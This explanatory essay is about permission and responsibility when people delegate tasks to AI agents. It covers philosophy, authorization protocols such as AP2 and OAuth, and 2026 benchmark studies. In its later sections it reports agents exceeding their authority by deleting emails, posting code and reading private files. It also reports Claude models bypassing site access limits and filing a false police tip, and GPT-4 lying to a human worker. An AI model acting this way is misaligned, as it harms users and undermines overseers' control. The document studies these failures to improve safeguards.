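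In a case from Warren Quinn that bears on toleration, a passenger is on a train heading towards drowning people she wants to save. She sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train, but she lets it run so that she can reach the people in the water. Quinn holds that she kills the person on the track, even though she does nothing, because the train acts as her agent. If she had let it run for an unrelated reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, she would only have let the person die.

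Suppose the noise refunds, which the manager never authorized, are costing the hotel's owners money. If she lets them continue because pleased guests write good reviews, the agent is serving her purpose, and by Quinn's reasoning the loss is something she does. She only allows the loss if she lets the refunds continue because she dreads calling the provider's helpline and would be relieved if a colleague switched them off. Two cases of toleration that look identical in the accounts can therefore differ considerably in how far they express the manager's will.

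The fact that she started the agent complicates this. The philosopher Nathan Hanna has studied people who set a harm in motion and could still stop it. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that he finds promising arguments for treating this as worse than merely allowing harm tend to make it equivalent to doing harm, while promising arguments for treating it as less bad than doing harm tend to make it equivalent to merely allowing harm. It therefore seems hard to defend a middle position for someone who watches their own agent go wrong.

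### Intended and foreseen effects

Whether someone does a thing or allows it is separate from whether they intend it. A driver can run somebody over and kill them without noticing, let alone intending it. A relative who lets a child drown in order to inherit intends the death, though they only allow it.

The doctrine of double effect depends on intention, and one traditional version is stated in terms of will and permission. According to the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person "may not positively will the bad effect but may permit it". Such an effect is "indirectly voluntary". "Permit" here means tolerating a side effect, whereas the manager permitted refunds because she wanted them paid.

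Her one rule covers both refunds she wills and refunds she only puts up with. Suppose she expects that one refund in fifty will go to a guest who faked a claim by holding an ice pack against the thermostat. She wills the forty-nine honest refunds as a class and puts up with the dishonest one. Bratman suggests a way to tell the difference. A marathon runner who expects to wear out her shoes does not look for ways to wear them out, or adjust her run according to how worn they are. Similarly, the manager would find out why and fix the agent if the honest refunds stopped, but would do nothing to bring back the false claims if those stopped.

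Calling the false claim a side effect does not free her from responsibility for it. Bratman thinks the runner may wear out her shoes *intentionally* without intending to, at least if she notices the wear and the shoes matter to her, for example because they are family heirlooms. He argues that we use the word "intentionally" partly to pick out the acts that people have to answer for. Defenders of double effect add that the good must be large enough to compensate for the harm, and Michael Walzer argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some burden themselves to reduce it. For the manager, that could mean spending an hour a week checking a sample of refunds.

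Ordinary judgments on these matters are less reliable than they feel. Joshua Knobe's experiments show that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who thinks the manager was careless may therefore overestimate how far she intended the false refunds.

### The start button

So far the agent's selection has been one step in a process that the manager started. When another person makes a free and informed choice partway through such a process, the resulting act usually becomes that person's own. Whether an AI agent's choice can have the same effect depends on what kind of thing the agent is.

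Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that permission given in advance cannot make a later act one's own, because the agent does not act at all. He begins with an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. The model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had prompted the model to reason at several points, but none had told it to lie.

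Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory to decide whose act the lie was. The factory does nothing until a person presses the start button, and then it runs until it has built a car or failed. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they carried out a program that was adaptable from the beginning and would have stayed still if no one had pressed the button.

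He then distinguishes delegation from *activation*. Delegation usually means handing a function to someone who accepts it and takes on responsibility for doing it. A program can't accept or refuse, so pressing the button is activation, and everything the program does afterwards is the execution of an input, however ingenious it looks.

Calderonio considers the objection that people also respond to outside triggers. He replies that a person woken by an alarm clock can still choose to stay in bed, while an algorithm cannot do anything without a trigger. He also considers the objection that a programmer could add a clause that makes the system refuse instructions at random. He answers that such a refusal would express the programmer's will, since the programmer put the clause there.

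The best reply, I think it fair to say, grants him the point about acceptance and denies that it matters here.

Acceptance explains why a delegate becomes responsible, but not why the act carries out the delegator's will. Calderonio notes that a delegate who is forced to act does not take on responsibility in the usual way. If a boss bullies a clerk into sending a false invoice, the clerk never freely accepted the task, and the invoice is if anything more clearly the boss's. Likewise, an AI agent's inability to refuse would not weaken the manager's connection to the refund.

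Unlike a button press, permission also has content, meaning that it covers some acts and not others. The manager's rule covers a €90 refund for a broken radiator but not doctoring the maintenance log, though both acts followed from the same button press. If only activation counted, both would be equally hers, as would any act that followed, whether she had commanded it, permitted it in advance or not permitted it at all. Calderonio seems to see the difficulty, since he says it may be too much to attribute the altered car entirely to the person who pressed the button, but he concludes that this person assumes full responsibility for the output.

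His answer about random refusals raises another problem for him. If a refusal expresses the will of the programmer who made it possible, then the choice of €90 over €80 presumably expresses the will of the people who built and trained the agent, as well as that of the person at the button.

### The responsibility gap

Others have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to hold those people responsible, and there is nobody else to blame. Calderonio quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, comparing programmers to parents whose children have left their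 care.

The argument relies on two conditions that go back to Aristotle: people are responsible only for what they control and know about. It challenges the argument from permission because the manager, asleep in another country, neither controls nor knows about the refund.

Calderonio lists Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among those who deny that any such gap exists, and Sven Nyholm among those who think it is real but solvable. Calderonio himself argues that people still have control, but that it has shrunk to the single act of starting the system. Unlike grown children, AI systems continue to need someone to start them. A commander who activates an AI weapon can therefore be to blame when it kills the wrong person, since he had a choice and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

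Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, concedes more to Matthias. In one of her examples, care-home robots help residents stand up and learn to suit each person's preferences. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is roaring outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders. Porter accepts that in some such cases the people involved lack control and knowledge, but she denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because responsibility can be traced back to the decision to delegate.

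Her account depends on distinguishing two senses of "responsible". A harm may be *attributable* to people, meaning that others can morally appraise them for it, without their being *blameworthy* for it. Tom's injury is attributable both to those who put the robot to work and to those who designed and approved it. They are to blame if they were negligent, left moral values out of their risk assessment, or had a purpose that did not justify imposing the risk. Unlike Calderonio's single person at the button, Porter's principals can include both a hotel manager and a software company.

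A sceptic could reply that Porter has moved the gap instead of closing it, since nobody is to blame for Tom's sore shoulders if everyone at the care home and the manufacturer was careful and had a good purpose. But many accidents that don't involve AI are also nobody's fault, and few people think they reveal a defect in the idea of responsibility. A more worrying case is one in which somebody was careless and the complexity of the system hides who it was. Porter's tracing helps there because it at least identifies the people whose decisions need examining.

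### Meaningful human control

If people often lack control at the moment of the act, what would earlier control have to look like? The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, in the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but not on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of it with two conditions, adapting a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

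The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The manager wants to compensate guests whose rooms were faulty. Her agent tracks this reason if it pays a guest whose heating failed and would have refused the same guest had the heating worked. An agent that pays whoever writes the longest complaint does not track it, even if the long complaints this month happen to come from guests whose heating failed.

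The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, or is in a position to. That person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects. Someone who fails to read the manual is not excused, because they were in a position to know.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching, so a well-tested agent can be under meaningful control while everyone is asleep. The conditions also strengthen the argument from permission at its weakest points. Tracking gives a reason to think an act belongs to the class a person willed, beyond the fact that their words happen to cover it. Tracing requires an understanding of how a system tends to choose, rather than just the knowledge that it will choose something.

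A system can be under human control without carrying out its user's will, because the reasons it tracks may be those of its designers or of society, and these can conflict with the user's. A booking agent that refuses to exploit a flaw in a gym's website, for example, responds to good human reasons against its user's wishes. The tracing condition raises a further problem. If it requires full understanding, nobody has meaningful control of a large language model, because even the developers understand its behaviour only in part. If a general idea of the risks is enough, the condition is easy to meet and comes close to Calderonio's claim that anyone who starts an autonomous system can foresee that it may go wrong.

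### Does accepting a risk mean willing what follows?

Suppose the room was cold and the log is accurate, so the €90 refund clearly falls within the manager's rule. The agent emails a confirmation to the address on the booking. The guest's former husband, whom she has been avoiding, can still read that account and learns where she is staying. The manager never thought of this, but she knew when she switched the agent on that it might cause some harm she could not predict.

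One view is that a person who starts an AI agent wills what follows, or comes close to willing it. Calderonio calls the press of the button the last relevant will that contributed to the harm. The person knew that the results were uncertain and could have left the agent off, but went ahead. Gamblers who lose likewise can't reclaim their stake on the grounds that they only meant to win. Fairness also supports this view, since a person who keeps the benefits of unexpected results should have to accept the losses too.

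However, a person who accepts a risk may have no attitude at all to the particular harm. The manager took no steps towards revealing the guest's whereabouts and did not have that outcome in mind. Bratman's runner does not intend to wear out her shoes, but she expects to. The manager did not expect the harm, so the reasoning that makes wearing out the shoes intentional does not apply to the manager. If accepting a risk meant willing the harm, everyone who drives to work or has children would will any unpredictable harm that came of it, which is absurd. Calderonio admits a related problem about harms that appear months or years after someone starts a system. He is inclined to hold the person responsible, but concedes that this responsibility does not fit easily into the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

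The second answer is more convincing about will, though the first has a point about harms of an expected kind. A gambler knows what losing involves, and Ben, the manager who tested his agent and set aside €3,000 a month, similarly knew what a bad refund would look like and decided he could tolerate some. When one occurs, it is fair to say that he had accepted it, even though he would have preferred it not to happen. But nobody had decided to tolerate a guest's former husband finding her. On Porter's account, that harm may still be attributable to the manager in that case, and she may be to blame if a little thought would have revealed the danger, but neither judgment requires that she willed it.

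The comparison with gambling also fails because gamblers stake their own money. Ben can accept losses on behalf of his hotel if that is part of his job. But the guest had no say in whether an AI agent would handle her booking, and the manager could not accept the risk for her.

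## How are the limits of a permission set?

The hotel manager's refund rule, up to €100 whenever the maintenance log confirms a fault, would fit on a sticky note. It is a better permission than many agents get, but it has no limit on the total, no end date and no advice about unclear log entries. A fuller version might read:

> Compensate guests whose rooms had a fault during their stay. You may read complaints, bookings and the maintenance log, and send refunds to the card that paid for the room. Pay no more than €100 to any guest and €1,500 in all. Stop on 31 August. An occasional undeserved refund is acceptable, but never reveal to an outsider where a guest is staying. Ask me first if the log is unclear or the guest has had a refund before.

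The sentences state, in order, a purpose, the permitted acts with their tools and data, a spending limit, an end date, the consequences the manager will and won't tolerate, and when the agent must ask.

The person writing a rule can easily leave out its purpose, because they already know it. But the purpose settles cases that the other limits don't. The sixty €99 refunds for the broken lobby radiator follow the rule on the sticky note, but since nobody was staying in the lobby, they don't follow the fuller version.

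### The delegation envelope

*Toward a Science of Intent*, published in April 2026, formally defines this kind of permission, which it calls a "delegation envelope". In this framework, an act consists of an operation, an object, some content, an actor, a tool and a time. Changing any of these can take the act outside the permission, so an agent might be allowed to draft a letter to a guest but not to send it, even though the words are the same.

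The envelope is the set of acts that pass four tests:

D(*K*) = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

*A* is the set of acts open to the agent at a given moment, *a* is one of them, and *K* is the permission. The symbol ∧ means "and". The four tests are whether the act is what the person asked for (σ, meaning), whether it rests on sources allowed under the permission (ε, evidence), whether the agent followed the permitted procedure (π), and whether the institution has authorized the act (ι).

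A €90 refund is within the permission set if the guest's room had a fault, the agent checked the current log and paid through the hotel's usual system, and the amount is within the manager's limits. If the agent relied on last month's copy of the log, the refund is outside the permission set even if the guest deserved it. Making any of these tests stricter can shrink the permission set but not enlarge it, unless the same revision gives the agent new tools.

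The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and refers the matter to a person or does nothing when an act falls outside. The formula has no boundary region, however, since every act is either in the set or not. In the paper's main example, a travel agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, and it should ask about an increase near that cap. The example gives no figure for "near", so whoever writes such a permission has to supply one.

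An agent often can't be sure that an act passes all four tests. The second version of the envelope allows for this, and requires more confidence for more severe acts:

D<sup>α</sup>(*K*) = { *a* ∈ *A* : P[ σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) | *h*, *K* ] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)) }

P is the probability that the act passes all four tests, given the permission *K* and the history *h* so far. *R*(*a*) is the act's severity score. The function α turns that score into the confidence the agent needs, which never falls as severity rises.

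Suppose the manager also lets her agent pay the hotel's regular suppliers for work they have done. Two invoices arrive from a plumber, one for €40 and one for €4,000. For each invoice, the agent is 98% confident that it passes the test of meaning, 96% for evidence, and 99% each for procedure and authority. If the tests are independent, the probability of passing all four is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.92.

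Let severity *R* run from 0 to 1, with the €40 payment at 0.1 and the €4,000 payment at 0.9, and let the required confidence be α(*R*) = 0.6 + 0.4*R*. The €40 payment then requires a confidence of 0.64 and the €4,000 payment requires 0.96. The agent pays the €40 and asks about the €4,000. To pay the €4,000 without asking, it would need to be about 99% sure on each of the four tests, because its overall confidence is the product of the four.

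Both requirements depend on estimates, so an overconfident agent would meet them. *Toward a Science of Intent* acknowledges that these estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed. It proposes a framework and experiments but reports no results.

An agent could also get round the threshold by paying the plumber €4,000 in a hundred instalments of €40, each of which passes. The paper therefore adds a test for whole sequences of acts, covering factors such as their order and cumulative risk. The test can also keep duties separate. For example, a firm may let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

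### Access tokens

A written permission constrains an agent only if the agent follows it, but software can enforce some limits regardless, usually with access tokens. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a user approves an application's request and an authorisation server issues a token that records the consent, its scope and its duration. The application presents the token to the server that holds the user's mail or files, so it never needs the user's password.

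The manager could give her agent a token that lets it read the maintenance log but not write to it. An agent that tried to falsify the log would then fail, whatever its reasons. Such limits protect against both bad judgement and prompt injection, in which hidden text in a guest's complaint, for example, tells the agent to pay a different card. *Overlaying Governance* argues that instructions in a prompt cannot reliably prevent such attacks once an agent has powerful tools, so the limits belong in the surrounding system.

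But tokens are a crude way to set limits. A scope that permits refunds doesn't normally require that the room had a fault, and a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. Agents also come up with acts that nobody thought to list. *Overlaying Governance* proposes conditions that the system checks at every request, such as an expiry after ten seconds, or access to a mailbox only from inside the company's network. It also recommends limiting which resources an agent can touch instead of listing every act. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets.

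### A purchase while the buyer is away

Payments need more than this, because a shop that has never met the buyer has to know whether her agent may spend her money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a buyer has authorised. Google announced the protocol in September 2025. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes its handover to an industry standards body, and the trade site PPC Land dates the handover to April 2026.

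Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that when consent comes in advance, banks and regulators will still want to know what the user authorised, what the agent could do under that authority, and whether the transaction stayed within it. Card systems don't routinely pass on what the user authorised. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is working on a way to share this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

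The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. In the first, the buyer sees the final basket and approves it. In the second, she approves conditions and leaves. These correspond closely to approval and standing permission. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a purchase of the second kind, a pair of limited-edition sneakers, which would go as follows:

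1. The buyer tells her shopping agent what she wants. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, for one pair in her size from a named shop, and a payment mandate, for up to $200 to that shop. Both are "open", meaning that they set conditions for a purchase whose details don't exist yet.
2. A separate screen shows her the conditions. Ordinary code runs this screen, with no language model involved. She confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They expire after an hour and contain a key that ties them to her agent, so another agent can't use them. The buyer leaves.
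3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and fills a basket. The shop signs the basket, which commits it to the contents and the price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this exact basket and signs them with its own key.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the company that holds the buyer's card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the amount and the shop against her conditions, then releases a payment token.
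6. The agent gives the shop this token and both checkout mandates. The shop checks that the basket matches what the buyer allowed and asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The processor checks the payment mandates again. It and the shop then return signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

If the shop can't tell whether the basket meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve that particular basket herself, instead of relying on her standing permission.

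The repeated checks make sense because AP2 assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and so treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent might still choose poorly among the items on the buyer's list, but it shouldn't be able to spend $2,000 at another shop, because the wallet and the shop check the purchase against what she signed rather than relying on the agent's account of what she wanted.

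The protocol's standard conditions cover shops, items, amounts, payment methods, dates and repeat purchases. They work better for buying sneakers than for buying concert tickets. One example in the documentation is a request for two tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions can easily express the price limit, but not "close to the main stage". Someone has to define a new condition, or the agent has to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets and rely on the buyer to notice if the list is wrong.

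### Limits on consequences

A permission needs to limit consequences as well as list permitted acts, because a limit on consequences also covers acts that nobody foresaw. For example, each of the sixty lobby refunds was under €100, so a cap on single payments would have let them all through. A total budget of €500 would have stopped the agent after the fifth. AP2 has such a budget for repeat purchases. Before each payment, a checker adds the new amount to everything already spent under the same mandate and rejects the payment if the sum exceeds the maximum.

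Another approach is to let an agent take only steps that people can undo. The travel agent in *Toward a Science of Intent* may hold a fare but not buy the ticket, and must release the hold if nobody approves the purchase. A security agent might be allowed to disconnect a suspicious computer from the network but not to delete its data. The reversible step often achieves most of what the person needed and leaves the final decision open until they return.

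The agent can ask for fresh consent before taking steps that people can't undo. Haklidir (2026) applies this to robots in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, scoring each physical act from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for irreversible. Moving a cup scores near 0 and a surgical incision near 1. An overall risk score combines irreversibility with the time since the person consented, the number of robots in the chain and the ambiguity of the original permission. If the risk score exceeds a threshold, the robot must ask again.

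In Haklidir's example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse. Three hours later, the third robot in the chain is about to give the patient some medicine. In the risk score, irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and the other three factors have weights of 0.2 each. Giving the medicine scores 0.6 for irreversibility, which adds 0.24 to the risk score. The three-hour gap adds 0.075, the length of the chain 0.12, and the vagueness of "daily care" 0.06, for a total of 0.495. This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks the patient first. Moving a pillow would score 0.215, so the robot would do it without asking.

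In a weighted sum, low scores on some factors can offset a very high score on another. With these weights, an incision that a patient had just requested from a single robot, in perfectly clear words, would score only 0.44. Haklidir avoids this problem by requiring fresh consent for any act whose irreversibility is 0.7 or more, whatever the total.

Reversibility is also hard to judge from the type of act. A confirmation email isn't ordinarily classed with surgery, but if it goes to the guest whose former husband can read her account, it can tell him where she is staying, and no later message can take that back. The manager's budget doesn't protect her either, since it limits only what the hotel can lose. The instruction never to reveal where guests are staying addresses her interests, but the agent can obey it only if it has some reason to suspect that someone else reads her mail.

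Asking about everything would avoid many of these problems, but then the manager would be back to clicking "approve" fifty times in a minute.

### Passing work to another agent

Agents increasingly give parts of a task to other agents, and a permission can lose detail each time. Haklidir's remedy starts with a structured record of consent that lists the person, the permitted acts, the places, the period and any exclusions. The record also includes a setting that allows the recipient to delegate further, which is off unless the person turns it on.

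If delegation does go ahead, a measure that Haklidir calls scope creep compares the result with the original permission:

scope creep = 1 − |*C*ₙ ∩ *S*₀| / |*C*ₙ|

*S*₀ is the set of acts the person originally permitted, and *C*ₙ is the set that the agent after *n* handovers treats as permitted. The symbol ∩ means the acts in both sets, and the vertical bars mean the number of acts in a set. Strictly, each member of a set is an act at a particular place and time, but the place and time can stay fixed in the hotel example.

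The manager permits her agent to read a complaint, check the log, refund up to €100 and email the guest. Her agent asks a guest-relations agent to "sort this out". That agent assumes it may make a refund, email the guest and offer a free night. Two of these three acts were in the original permission, so scope creep is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The guest-relations agent then asks a booking agent to arrange the free night and "keep the guest happy". The booking agent assumes it may email the guest, book the night, upgrade the room and enrol the guest in the loyalty scheme. Only the email was in the original permission, so scope creep rises to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Each agent made a fairly reasonable guess about what the previous one wanted.

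Haklidir also describes the consent after the first handover as a subset of the original scope. If that were true, scope creep would always be zero. The measure is useful only if *C*ₙ stands for what an agent believes it may do, which can be more than anyone has permitted.

*Overlaying Governance* would prevent the creep by requiring permissions to narrow at every handover, a property known as attenuation. The guest-relations agent could receive the power to make refunds and send emails, but could not create a power to give away rooms. Ordinary tokens make this cumbersome, because a chain of agents needs several tokens nested inside one another. AP2 says that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but its current specification doesn't cover such handovers.

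Even strict narrowing of permissions can lose relevant information. Suppose the guest asks the hotel to telephone her and never to email. The first agent reads this, then tells the second to "send the guest her confirmation" and supplies the email address on the booking. Scope creep is zero, because emailing guests was among the four acts the manager permitted, but the second agent doesn't know that this guest asked not to be emailed.

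The measure also counts every act equally. An agent that believes it has a hundred powers, and is wrong only about the power to sell the hotel, would score 0.01.

### Unclear words and open doors

All these mechanisms begin with something a person said. Haklidir imagines a resident who tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". That robot assigns the kitchen to a second, which arranges for a third to throw out expired food. Whether tidying includes throwing things away depends on what the resident's words mean, and a precise record of consent doesn't settle that. Under Haklidir's scheme, the system stops before throwing anything out and shows the resident a list of the items.

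*Toward a Science of Intent* concedes that its framework moves ambiguity into documents that people can inspect but doesn't remove it. It suggests detecting some of this ambiguity by rewording a permission without changing its meaning and checking whether the same acts still pass. If ten refunds pass under at least one of two wordings, but only eight pass under both, the envelope has a stability of 0.8 for that pair. A low score suggests that the agent's authority depends on how the permission happens to be worded. A high score doesn't show that the agent has understood the permission, since it can misunderstand every version in the same way.

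A signed mandate is good evidence of what a buyer approved, but weaker evidence that she understood it. The shopping agent can misunderstand her request before she signs, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how it should interpret the request or draft the conditions. If she asks for running shoes and signs a mandate that lists fashion sneakers, every later check will confirm that the purchase matches what she signed.

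An agent's access is even weaker evidence of what it is permitted to do. As *Overlaying Governance* explains, a token's scope limits what an application may do for a user, but does not determine what the user is entitled to do. A hotel clerk's agent may hold a token that gives it access to the payroll because an administrator ticked the wrong box. The agent can raise the clerk's salary, but that does not mean the hotel agreed to the raise. Access can also be too narrow, as when the manager authorises refunds but forgets to connect the agent to the payment system.

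Heyneman's agent needed only a way to exchange messages in order to agree to the Davos sponsorship. A cap on his card might have blocked the payment, but the agent could still have promised to pay. A scope that lets an agent send messages normally covers both making an enquiry and accepting a contract, and limiting the agent to drafts would have stopped both. To allow enquiries but block acceptances, a system would have to judge what each message commits the agent's owner to, and the token was meant to avoid that kind of interpretation.

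## Does permission work in practice?

An access token can stop the hotel manager's agent from writing to the maintenance log, but it can't determine whether "sort out the complaint" covers a free night. She relies on the agent to respect limits like that, even though it could easily cross them. If the agent asks her first, the safeguard depends on her reading the question before she answers. Studies published in 2026 measured how often agents exceed their limits and how often people fail to notice what they are approving.

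### A benchmark for authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user called Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent sends her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails were promotions, so she lost nothing important. A test that measured only harm would pass this agent, even though Emily had asked only for suggestions.

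The AuthorizationBench benchmark scores whether an agent completed a task separately from whether it stayed within its authority. Each task has an instruction, a list of results that count as completing it, and a list of acts that the instruction did not authorise. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post from the user's account. One agent posted a reply that contained sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. It completed the task but exceeded its authority, and a user who read only the final report would have seen a success.

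Nothing in the test environment blocks the unauthorised act, and no text the agent can read explicitly forbids it, so the agent has to infer the boundary from the request. Zhang and colleagues also checked that an agent could finish every task without crossing that boundary.

The 286 tasks are variations on 44 real cases of overstepping from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. They cover ten fields, from travel to healthcare. Each task puts some pressure on the agent. The instruction may be vague, an expired instruction may remain in the agent's memory, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure comes from malicious text planted by an outsider.

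The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's own harness, did so in 10.5%, and the worst, GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness, in 26.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That is too strong for ordinary use, because the tasks are based on known failures and deliberately add pressure. But the benchmark counts only the acts on its lists, so it misses any other overstepping.

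An agent's success rate did not predict whether it would stay within its authority. Configurations that completed between 93% and 97% of the tasks ranged from the lowest rate of overstepping to the highest. Some agents exceeded their authority and still failed the task. When asked to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

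### When agents overstep

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Perhaps extra reasoning helps an agent both notice limits and think of more things to do, though the experiment can't show that.

Higher stakes didn't reliably make the agents more careful either. In 91 pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues varied only how sensitive the affected items were. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised act would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that may be due to chance. The delegation envelope would require more confidence before a more severe act, but these agents showed little sign of applying such a rule unprompted.

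Across 87 matched pairs, agents went wrong more often under ordinary pressures such as vague wording (23.5%) than under malicious text (17.6%). This may be because developers have worked hard on making agents resist planted instructions. If so, a user's own vague wording is now the larger danger in tasks like these.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration, the agent went outside its authority at least once. The figure would be about 47% if each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, so an agent that oversteps on a task tends to do so again when it repeats that task. A trial run like Ben's, on last year's complaints, is therefore a fairly good guide to what an agent will do with a permission.

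Even outsiders with the full record can disagree about where authority ends. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its judgments about authority in 97. In one of the other three, the user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. It also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this exceeded the request, while the model classed it as harmless context. Most people would probably consider the extra details harmless too, but a performer who was keeping the venue secret would not.

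### Asking first

The agents could also ask questions of a user played by another language model. This user agreed to anything within the task and refused anything on the forbidden list, but never volunteered a warning. Agents asked it a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest.

The gap remains after statistical adjustment for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the field of work, but it is still a correlation. Whatever leads an agent to ask may also make it careful in other ways, and the tasks that prompt questions may be easier to get right. To test whether asking itself helps, researchers would have to randomly choose runs in which agents must ask and prevent them from asking in the rest.

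In 313 runs, an agent both asked at least one question and overstepped. In 214 of these (68.4%), every question came after the first unauthorised act, so the questions can't have prevented that breach, though the answers might have prevented another.

### Claude on real websites

Overstepping also happens outside simulated environments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models on live systems. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, for example, and elsewhere worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each agency. It withholds many details to protect the organisations involved,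 so outsiders can't easily check its assessment of the impact.

In one public case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip to police in Philadelphia about an unsolved homicide. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

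The wording of that job seems to cover the tip, since the police form was on a webpage and filling in a form is a natural example of a task. But the job called for *examples*, which no detective needed to read. As with the refunds for the lobby radiator, the wording allowed an act that the purpose ruled out. Nobody at Anthropic picked the page or the task, so the company willed the exercise as a whole but very little of what happened in Philadelphia.

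Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This limit does not depend on how a model interprets its instructions. If Anthropic had learned of the bypasses and left the evaluations unchanged, it would have been more accurate to describe any further bypasses as tolerated than as unexpected.

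### What people approve

Many systems require a person's approval before an agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, since most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. In a more informative experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused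 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic had a reason to publish these numbers, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Developers working on their own files might read more closely. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain by indifference alone, since the testers had no more at stake at the beginning than at the end.

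Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how much an approval reveals. People approve about 97 in 100 prompts of all kinds and about 86 in 100 dangerous ones. So learning that someone clicked "approve" barely changes the odds that the command was one they would have refused on reflection. By the fiftieth prompt, when people approve about 95 in 100 dangerous commands, the click reveals almost nothing. (The figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is only approximate.)

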